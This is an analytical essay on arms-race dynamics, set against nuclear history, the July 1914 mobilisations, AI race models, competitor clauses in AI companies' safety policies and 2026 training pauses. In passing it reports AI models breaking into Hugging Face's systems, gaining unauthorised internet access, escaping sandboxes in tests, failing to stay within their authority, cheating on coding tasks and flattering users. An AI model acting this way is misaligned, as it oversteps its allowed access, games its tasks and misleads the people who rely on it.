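British intelligence concluded in January 1944 that Germany was not doing large-scale work on an atomic bomb. In November, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that confirmed this. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, when he learned there would be no German bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany had surrendered. The Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project,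 tested its own bomb in 1949.

The original fear was understandable. Nazi Germany was an aggressor, so the deterrence model described its intentions correctly, and a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. In the terms of the example above, the danger of being unarmed was so great that even a small chance of a German bomb justified building an American one. But the bomb the United States built to forestall a German one then frightened the Soviet Union.

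The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a clearer error. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were making missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

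The missile gap was in America's favour, and Khrushchev had been bluffing to hide Soviet weakness. American spy satellites returned their first successful photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and later accounts put the true number at about four.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters within weeks of taking office that he saw no missile gap. The new administration still expanded its missile forces, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. Mistaken estimates were only part of the reason, since the air force had asked for many more missiles than it got. But McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He added that the Soviet build-up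 then under way was partly a reaction to the American one.

### Reacting to presumed progress in AI

American politicians have proposed weakening the rules on AI because of what they think China might achieve. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the ban never became law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. That March, OpenAI had written to the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

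Gilad Abiri, a law professor, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice". It assumes that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that the extra speed makes the country safer. He disputes all three. His evidence against the first is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The lag in months didn't necessarily shrink as fast, and the same caveat applies to the similar figure from China Daily.

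The episode is weaker evidence of a spiral than it first appears. Abiri himself argues that technology companies wanted less regulation anyway and that China gave them a patriotic reason to ask for it. But a Chinese official would have trouble telling whether lobbying or fear motivated the lawmakers, and either way would see a rival's lawmakers trying to remove restraints on its AI companies.

Companies also use the race to push their own staff. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) mentions that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks, which he described as necessary to win the race to AGI.

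### When does restraint pay?

Abraham and colleagues model the race as a single choice that two countries make at the same time. Each can develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate, which means spending less effort on reducing risk. One country will reach AGI first and receive $A$, while the other receives $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability $x$, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose $c$, which represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control over the AI.

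Suppose a country expects its rival to keep to the baseline pace. By accelerating, it raises its own chance of winning from 0.5 to $1-x$. Acceleration therefore pays when

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, though both would be better off if neither did. When the left-hand side is smaller than $c$, the race becomes a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Neither country gains by breaking mutual restraint alone. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will incur $c$ in any case, so it may as well try to win.

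Misreading matters most in the coordination game. If, for illustration, $A$ is 100, $B$ is 40 and $x$ is 0.3, the left-hand side is 12. If $c$ is 10, both countries race. If $c$ is 15, both would prefer mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the other will. If $c$ is 60, the threshold falls to 20 percent. A country that slightly underestimates its rival's caution may therefore start a race that neither wanted, and the smaller the agreed danger, the more easily this happens.

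The RAND report also considers a race with many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability $p$. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\Big[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\Big] < C-F$$

Here $C$ is what each country earns per round while both hold back, and $F$ is what a country earns per round if it alone accelerates. With $c$ at 10, the bracket equals 2. Holding back then needs to earn only about 0.1 more per round than accelerating if AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each round, but 2 more if the chance is 50 percent. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as leaders come to believe that AGI is near. Companies that make money by releasing better models sooner may also earn more by accelerating, in which case $C-F$ is negative and a prisoner's dilemma remains one even if AGI is distant.

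The model assumes that both countries have the same information and agree about the benefits and dangers. It also assumes that two accelerating countries create no more danger than one. If the second added to the danger, a country might prefer to hold back even if its rival was racing.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about restraint. They accept the assumptions of those who advocate a race to superintelligence: the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and care above all about survival. But they argue that these assumptions make racing disastrous. A rival would have reason to attack the project before it finished. A system able to defeat any army would be a mortal danger if its makers lost control of it, and if they kept control, a few people would have enough power to overthrow democracy at home.

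They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for a coordination game in which both sides strongly prefer mutual restraint. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore believe that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

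That argument depends mostly on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, and if it were worth more than 10, the prisoner's dilemma would return. Katzke and Futerman show how a state could reason its way into racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build one.

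Whether leaders see the race as a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how dangerous they think it is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, but it assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that a complete pause carries none. Donald Trump's public remarks suggest that he thinks the prize is much larger and the danger much smaller than the paper assumes. A Chinese leader who saw the race as a trust dilemma would still have reason to race against an American president who did not.

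### Does it help to know more about the rival?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that better information can make a race more dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level between zero and one. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, there is a 20 percent chance of disaster. A number $e$, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At $e=1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

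Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity ($e=1$), capability matters a lot ($\mu=2$) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity ($e=0.5$), capability matters little ($\mu=0.5$) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands cannot tell when cutting corners would win the race. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, hoping to make up for their weakness. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts corners if second place is close behind, but can be completely safe if its lead is large enough. Public information can still be safer than private information if enmity is low, as in the second row.

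This gives some support to Dario Amodei's hope that a large lead would leave room for caution. But capability is fixed in the model. In reality, a rival that learns it is far behind may spend more, steal the technology or attack, any of which would make a large lead less safe than the formula implies.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) explain why revealing capabilities can have opposite effects. States may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and compete harder. In their model, the better performer sometimes loses, and a race is more decisive when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The race that Armstrong and colleagues studied is as decisive as possible because the highest score always wins,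 so even a tiny lead is worth a great deal of risk.

The missile gap shows that discovering a large difference in strength does not always calm the weaker side. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced how far ahead the United States was. Within a year Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to close the gap quickly.

These models don't weaken the case for checking whether a rival is keeping a promise, because they concern information about capability. The belief-updating example and the trust dilemma depend instead on information about intentions and restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that would stop developing a dangerous technology if and only if their rivals stopped. When these firms cannot monitor one another well, their competition becomes a war of attrition, in which each carries on hoping the others will give up first. In practice,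 the two kinds of information are hard to separate, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman identified with inspections.

Researchers disagree about how a state or firm behaves when it falls behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that trailing in a race leads to unsafe development, which matches what Armstrong and colleagues expect of weak teams that know only their own capability. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a formal study of states, finds that a laggard waits until it has caught up with the leader before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

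### Would a faster race be safer?

If uncertainty causes the trouble, getting through the uncertain period quickly might help, as Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. She argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI arrives, when rivals know that something important is coming but cannot judge each other's progress or intentions. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

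Kreps thinks that AGI could reduce misunderstanding. She imagines governments and companies building their own systems to simulate crises and testing them with shared methods. Such a system might show a leader how a rival government would see a blockade. Even partial agreement about likely consequences would give diplomats a basis for negotiation. She accepts that AI systems make errors that could add up over several steps of a decision, and wants armies to test the systems early.

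Miles Brundage, who writes in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger. Competitors cut corners to get ahead, and the consequences grow as the technology becomes more powerful. He points out that companies sometimes used to hold back new models for many months, but by 2025 the outside safety tests they described typically lasted days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written into their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

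If tests were shorter because companies had become better at testing, Brundage argues, they would catch more problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and several coding systems cheated on their tasks. This is reasonable evidence that competition has made companies less careful with consumer products. It is weaker evidence about armies, which may be more cautious with weapons than companies are with chatbots. Brundage expects rivalry to reduce that caution.

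Part of the dispute comes from different forecasts. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right about the pace, the long period of ambiguity that worries Kreps will hardly happen, and the world will have chosen to move fast without the openness she wants to accompany that speed.

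Kreps's argument depends heavily on that openness. She assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, and she admits that a state which reveals these things may lose out to one that doesn't. If racing makes laboratories more secretive, faster progress will remove the information that was supposed to make it safe. Her argument also requires the ambiguity to end when AGI arrives. The nuclear precedent suggests otherwise. Both superpowers had hydrogen bombs well before the Cuban crisis and knew the weapons worked, yet they still misread each other's intentions. Satellites corrected the mistaken belief in a missile gap, which faster missile production would not have done.

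Brundage's argument holds only if competition, rather than inexperience, causes the carelessness, and if people would use the extra time in a slower race for safety. He has decent evidence for the first condition, at least for companies. The second is less certain, since a slow race conducted in secret could leave rivals frightened for longer, as Kreps fears. But her remedy works only if rivals stay open with each other while they race, and the RAND model suggests that they will find restraint harder as AGI gets closer. Brundage has the stronger case unless someone can show how states would stay open under that pressure.

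## How do automatic schedules push a competition forward?

In most formal models of racing, each side decides in every round whether to build. Real governments and companies make many of these decisions in advance by adopting a plan, rule or timetable under which preparations continue unless someone stops them. These automatic schedules save time and argument, but they also mean that a state can alarm its rival without anyone in its government making a new decision.

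Most thinking about automatic schedules goes back to the outbreak of the First World War, when Europe's great powers moved their armies by train, following plans that had taken years to write. Historians have considerably weakened the argument, common for decades, that July 1914 proved such plans could force unwilling leaders into war.

### July 1914, day by day

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, secured a promise of German support on 5 July, and on 23 July gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands. According to 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, Austro-Hungarian leaders made the demands harsh so that Serbia would refuse. Serbia accepted almost all of them, but Austria-Hungary rejected the reply. Russia saw itself as Serbia's protector, and France was Russia's ally.

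To mobilise, an army called up its reservists, equipped them and took them by train to the frontier. General staffs spent years perfecting the timetables, as The National Archives' *Timetable mobilisation* explains, because the first army to finish might win before the other was ready. The orders came in this sequence:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Serbia mobilises. Austria-Hungary orders mobilisation against Serbia only. |
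| 26 July | Russia begins a "period preparatory to war", which its ministers approved over the previous two days. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary only. |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilisation. |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilisation. Germany gives Russia 12 hours to stop. |
| 1 August | France and Germany order general mobilisation. Germany declares war on Russia. |
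| 2–4 August | Germany invades Luxembourg, declares war on France and invades Belgium. Britain declares war on Germany. |

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once, and its war plan relied on Russia mobilising slowly. Most of the army would go west through Belgium and defeat France in about six weeks, while a small force held the east. The main army would then cross Germany by rail to meet the Russians. Each day that Russia mobilised while Germany waited left Germany less time to defeat France. The plan also depended on the railways through the Belgian fortress city of Liège, so German troops had to attack it within days of the first order, before the rest of the army had assembled. Mobilising therefore committed Germany to invading Belgium, whereas Russia and France could mobilise and then wait behind their own frontiers.

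Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, as a warning that would not threaten Germany. Russia's generals objected that they had no proper timetable for this, and that if they improvised one and Germany then joined in, their trains and reservists would be in the wrong places. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July, withdrew his approval that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and gave in to his generals the next afternoon.

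Wilhelm had a similar argument on 1 August. His ambassador in London had mistakenly reported that Britain might stay neutral if Germany attacked only Russia, so Wilhelm told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that it would arrive as a disorderly crowd without supplies. In 1913, the general staff had stopped maintaining a plan for war against Russia alone. Wilhelm still held up the advance into Luxembourg for several hours, until a correction arrived from London. After the war, the general who had run the army's railway section wrote a book to show that he could have sent four of the seven armies east by mid-August.

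Austria-Hungary had already started sending its Second Army towards Serbia when it became clear that Russia would fight. The chief of staff wanted the army on the Russian front instead, but his railway officers told him the trains would have to finish their journey first. Much of the army went south, got off, and reached the Russian front weeks late.

### Did the timetables take the choice away?

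The British historian A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War a "war by timetable". In *The Guns of August* (1962), Barbara Tuchman wrote that heads of state tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Van Evera (1984) explained that the schedules seemed so urgent because leaders wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage, and so felt unsafe letting a rival finish mobilising first.

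In the central essay of *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg doubts that leaders lost control, because the Russian and French governments knew very well what mobilisation could lead to. The Russian ministers who approved the preparatory measures knew that Germany might respond, and they tried to keep the measures secret, which would have been pointless if they had thought them harmless. On 30 July, France urged Russia to claim that it was slowing its preparations while continuing them.

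Trachtenberg argues that German generals pressed for action mainly because they were learning what Russia was doing, not just because they were following a timetable. Moltke wrote on 28 July 1914 that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day. He also did not share the general confidence in a short war. In 1905 he had predicted that a war with France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle".

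Mobilisation also started serious diplomacy. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had assumed that Russia was bluffing. On 29 July he learned of its partial mobilisation, and at three the next morning he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. By 31 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was prepared to say that Britain would stay out if France and Russia rejected a reasonable German proposal. But news of Russia's general mobilisation had probably reached Berlin before the telegram saying so was drafted. Trachtenberg therefore thinks it largely correct that mobilisation cut the negotiations short, but he adds that there would have been little negotiation without the danger mobilisation created.

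When political aims conflicted with the timetable, leaders often put the political aims first. France kept its troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no accidental clash could make it look like the aggressor, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*. *War Planning*, a collection on the plans of 1914, describes planning as a constantly changing process in which anxious people made last-minute reversals. The historian Holger Herwig emphasises that only five, eight or perhaps ten people made the decisions in each country he and his co-authors studied. Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, concludes that political rivalries, not railways, caused the war, and that leaders were more willing to gamble over them because they hoped the war would be short.

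Two of Trachtenberg's critics in the exchange give timetables an even smaller role. Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. If so, it matters little who mobilised first. Stephen Schuker agrees that Germany was looking for an excuse to strike. Trachtenberg answers that French and Russian leaders also thought war might be better sooner than later. They disagree about who was to blame, but neither side thinks that railway timetables forced the decision.

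The general claim holds in a weaker form. Timetables made each day of waiting more dangerous and left diplomats less time, and planners had discarded useful options before the crisis began. Germany had no plan for fighting only Russia, and Russia had no good plan for threatening only Austria-Hungary. Leaders could still refuse to act, but by then refusing meant accepting a serious military risk based on assurances from people they distrusted.

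### Rules that a rival's act sets off

The troop trains of 1914 were hard to stop halfway because a half-moved army was weaker than one that had stayed at home. Governments and companies can also limit their own choices with a rule that takes effect when a rival takes a particular action. Or they can invest so much in a project that abandoning it seems worse than continuing, even though nothing physically prevents them from stopping.

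The clearest rules of this sort come from nuclear strategy. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a good enough first strike could destroy many of the other side's missiles in their silos. Both superpowers therefore prepared to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land. In the United States, the president could choose whether to launch, but every step before his decision followed a set procedure, which a false alarm could also start.

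The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which Western writers call the "dead hand", entered service in 1985. Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the general staff failed, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire special rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet leaders reportedly considered and rejected a fully automatic version. Rendall and colleagues nonetheless treat Perimeter as a precedent for automating launch decisions.

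Perimeter may have made a crisis safer in one respect. A Soviet leader who received an ambiguous warning could wait, because retaliation would follow even if the attack was real and killed him. Launch on warning gives a leader a reason to act early instead. An automatic rule can therefore increase or relieve the pressure to act early, depending on what triggers the rule. Because the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, the system could not reassure or deter anyone abroad.

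### The competitor clauses

AI companies have written rules that depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards for its most dangerous models, has included such a rule since April 2025. If another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

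Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes restraint depend on the company's position in the race. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Unlike a mobilisation order, both clauses leave the decision to executives. A rival's release removes a reason to hold back but doesn't oblige either company to act. Still, the clauses push only towards less caution, since neither requires a company to become more careful when its rival is careful.

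Suppose three companies' safeguards score 10, 8 and 5 on a made-up scale. If the first two each promise only to stay one point above the least careful company, both can drop to 6. They can go lower only if the third company weakens its safeguards too. OpenAI's other conditions would slow this decline if it applied them strictly, but it would have to apply them on incomplete evidence because it cannot see all of a rival's safeguards.

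Anthropic's condition has a different weakness. When two companies are level, a policy like Anthropic's would not require either to pause, because neither has a significant lead. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, companies that know each other's capabilities skimp most on safety when they are level. The policy would still bind a company that was far ahead, but that company would also find pausing easiest.

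These rules may not last. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had been prompted to change its safety practices after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and after it concluded that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level.

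### A thirty-day deadline and a trillion dollars

The Pentagon has set a schedule that starts when a company decides to release a model. In a memorandum on AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, called for arrangements with suppliers that let the armed forces use the latest models "within 30 days of public release". He made this a main criterion in buying models and told the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its makers intend.

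Under this rule, military deadlines depend on commercial release dates. If OpenAI brings a release forward because Anthropic has a new product, soldiers may get the model sooner even though the military didn't ask for it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, so a Chinese planner who took the deadline literally would expect American forces to be able to use it by 17 December. This makes civilian and military releases even harder to distinguish.

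But the deadline is much easier to interrupt than a mobilisation. The department can miss it or the secretary can waive it, whereas halting a mobilisation partway could strand an army between two fronts. The deadline also starts only when a model is made public, so a company that delays a release delays the military deadline as well.

Data-centre contracts are harder to escape because so much money is involved. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. One contract, with the cloud company Oracle, was reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years. Customers with long contracts often have to pay for computing capacity whether they use it or not, and chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. A company with such contracts needs new products to bring in the money to pay for them.

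Suppose a company pays $50 billion a year for compute. Leaving all of it idle for 11 days would waste about $1.5 billion. Stopping a training run would waste less, because the company can use many of the same chips to serve customers or test safeguards. The contracts therefore give companies a stronger reason to find paying uses for their chips than to finish any particular model.

Companies can scale back even very large commitments. By February 2026, OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030, according to CNBC. This figure covers a different period from the earlier one, so the cut was smaller than it looks. But a company that can lower its plans within months has more freedom than the phrase "too costly to abandon" implies.

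Gavin's comparison of railways with cyber weapons suggests another difference from 1914. AI schedules are easier to change than railway timetables and harder for outsiders to read. Everyone could see railways, and the purpose of troop trains was obvious once they started moving. Rivals can also see data centres being built, but the plans for the models inside them involve software and staff time, which a company can rearrange quickly and without telling anyone.

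### What stopped in 2026

AI companies interrupted their own schedules several times in 2026, which is the best evidence that people can still override them. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models for some kinds of internal research. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI used the time to harden its test environments and expand monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

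OpenAI paused only some of its training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned runs were still on hold while smaller training and testing continued. OpenAI restarted the largest of these runs on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. It said meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic had meanwhile halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

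OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. To test its defences, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But it announced this only on 23 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, a rival could have believed that the pause was still in force, which limits the pause's value as a signal.

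Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, the day before the pause ended. Both companies had presumably planned these launches long before, so the launches are weak evidence that anyone tried to exploit the pause. They do show that a company that pauses alone cannot count on its rivals to wait.

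On 28 September OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but did not reliably stay within its authority. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Seven weeks later OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep some future models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had made this a general policy. Keeping a model in-house would slow the commercial race, but the company could still use it to build the next one, and outsiders would see even less of that work.

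The most deliberate delay came from Anthropic. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic, which had continued to release models through the autumn, also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei said no incident had forced the delay. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only 11 days before the announcement, so one might expect investor pressure to have been strong.

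Smaller research continues during the delay, which Amodei said he would extend if security had not improved enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people.

These pauses are strong evidence against the idea that AI companies are locked into their schedules. Developers can save a training run's state and resume it later, so stopping one does much less damage than stopping a mobilisation did. The pauses are weaker evidence that companies would stop when doing so might lose them the race. OpenAI's longest complete interruption of reinforcement learning on its latest models lasted two weeks, and Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks. If American companies lead their Chinese rivals by about six months, as Jake Sullivan estimated,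 six weeks is nearly a quarter of that lead, so Amodei can accept a delay of that length and still believe he is ahead.

He has also said why he would not go much further. In the essay announcing the delay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he called a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. A pause that threatened Anthropic's lead would test that promise much more than the present delay does, and the policy the company adopted in February does not require such a pause.

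## How does AI change the time leaders have in a crisis?

Anthropic's executives could take weeks to decide whether to delay a training run, but a president whose officers report incoming missiles has minutes to decide how to respond. Many people who study AI and war fear that AI will leave leaders with less time in other kinds of crisis too.

The decision window is the time between a warning and the last moment at which a response still works. It opens when sensors or people detect an attack and closes when there is just enough time left to send an order and carry it out. Within that window, officers interpret the warning and leaders consult each other. Leaders can use the remaining time to judge how to respond.

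Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, sensors need 3 minutes to detect it, and sending and carrying out an order takes 5. That leaves a window of 22 minutes. If officers spend 5 minutes interpreting the warning and 4 reaching the president and his advisers, 13 minutes remain for judgement. Software that cut interpretation to 1 minute would leave 17 minutes for judgement. But if the rival then deployed a weapon that arrived in 15 minutes, only 2 minutes would remain, even with the software.

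### What AI does to each part of the window

The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI could detect a launch sooner, which would give leaders back some of the time that faster missiles have taken away. But developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones, and a rival might find ways to fool it.

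AI can both save and use up the time leaders have to interpret information in a crisis. It can sort through radar tracks and satellite images faster than any staff, which may help leaders pick out the signals that matter. But *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) notes that new technologies also produce more data during a crisis, and that people under time pressure fall back on mental shortcuts. Some of the data may be fake. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen warns that a third party could spread false reports of a missile launch during a crisis between nuclear rivals. In 2018 an official in Hawaii mistakenly sent a phone alert about an incoming missile, and the authorities took 38 minutes to send a correction, by which time a real intercontinental missile would have landed.

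AI probably saves leaders the least time on consultation. Software can write a briefing or translate a message in seconds, but a president still has to talk to generals and allies, and perhaps wait for the rival to reply. Leaders could save time most easily by consulting fewer people, but they might then miss an important objection.

Sending a launch order already takes little time, because the superpowers automated much of the process during the Cold War. In the American system, a person had to start the emergency message, and machines then delivered the order to commanders in the field. More automation would save little time unless machines also decided whether to send the order, which would leave no person able to refuse to give it.

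Faster execution gives one side more time to decide at the other's expense. If a country's forces can respond in one minute instead of five, its leader can wait four minutes longer before deciding. But those forces can also attack with less warning, which leaves the rival's leader less time. This is a security dilemma over decision time, and it gives the rival a reason to automate too.

### What a second check is worth

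Time is valuable in a crisis mainly because it lets people check what they have seen. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack is under way. A sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time. After an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is

$$\frac{0.001\times 0.99}{0.001\times 0.99+0.999\times 0.01}\approx 0.09$$

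Real attacks are so rare that even with such an accurate sensor, false alarms outnumber true ones by about ten to one.

Now suppose an equally accurate, independent second sensor checks the same event. If it also detects an attack, the chance of a real one rises from 9 percent to about 91 percent. If it detects nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent, where it was before the first alarm. Speed becomes dangerous when it leaves no time for this second check. If the check takes four minutes, a president with 13 minutes can wait for it, but one with only two must decide while the chance of a real attack is still 9 percent.

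Checking one warning system against a second is much less useful if both make the same mistakes, as they might if their developers trained them on the same simulated attacks. If the second system repeats half of the first one's false alarms, alarms from both mean only about a 16 percent chance of an attack. A president who thought the systems were independent would believe the chance was 91 percent.

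Fear can also make leaders feel they don't need a second check. If they already put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10 because relations are bad, a single alarm raises their estimate to about 92 percent, even though the sensor is no more reliable than it was before the crisis.

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had to judge an alarm of this kind while on watch at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet network of early-warning satellites. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very tense. Oko reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system. The alarm was indeed false, and sunlight reflecting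 off clouds had most likely triggered it.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have looked for confirmation before acting, so it is hard to know how close the false alarm came to causing a war. But he did check the alarm independently, by comparing it with what he knew about how an attack would probably begin.

A similar thing happened during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, as *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* recounts from a book by Scott Sagan. A bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, and the alert spread to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, it wrongly set off the alarm that meant war had begun. An officer realised the mistake before interceptors carrying nuclear weapons took off.

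### Could a war start in a flash?

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and mostly recovered within half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to the market and to each other. Paul Scharre used this comparison in *Army of None* (2018) to warn of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons set each other off before people can intervene.

Suppose two navies have each authorized their drones to fire in self-defense. One drone mistakes a turn for an attack and fires. The other side's drones fire back, and within minutes both fleets have lost ships. Each government must decide whether the other meant to start a war, and each has reason to fear that it will lose more ships if it waits.

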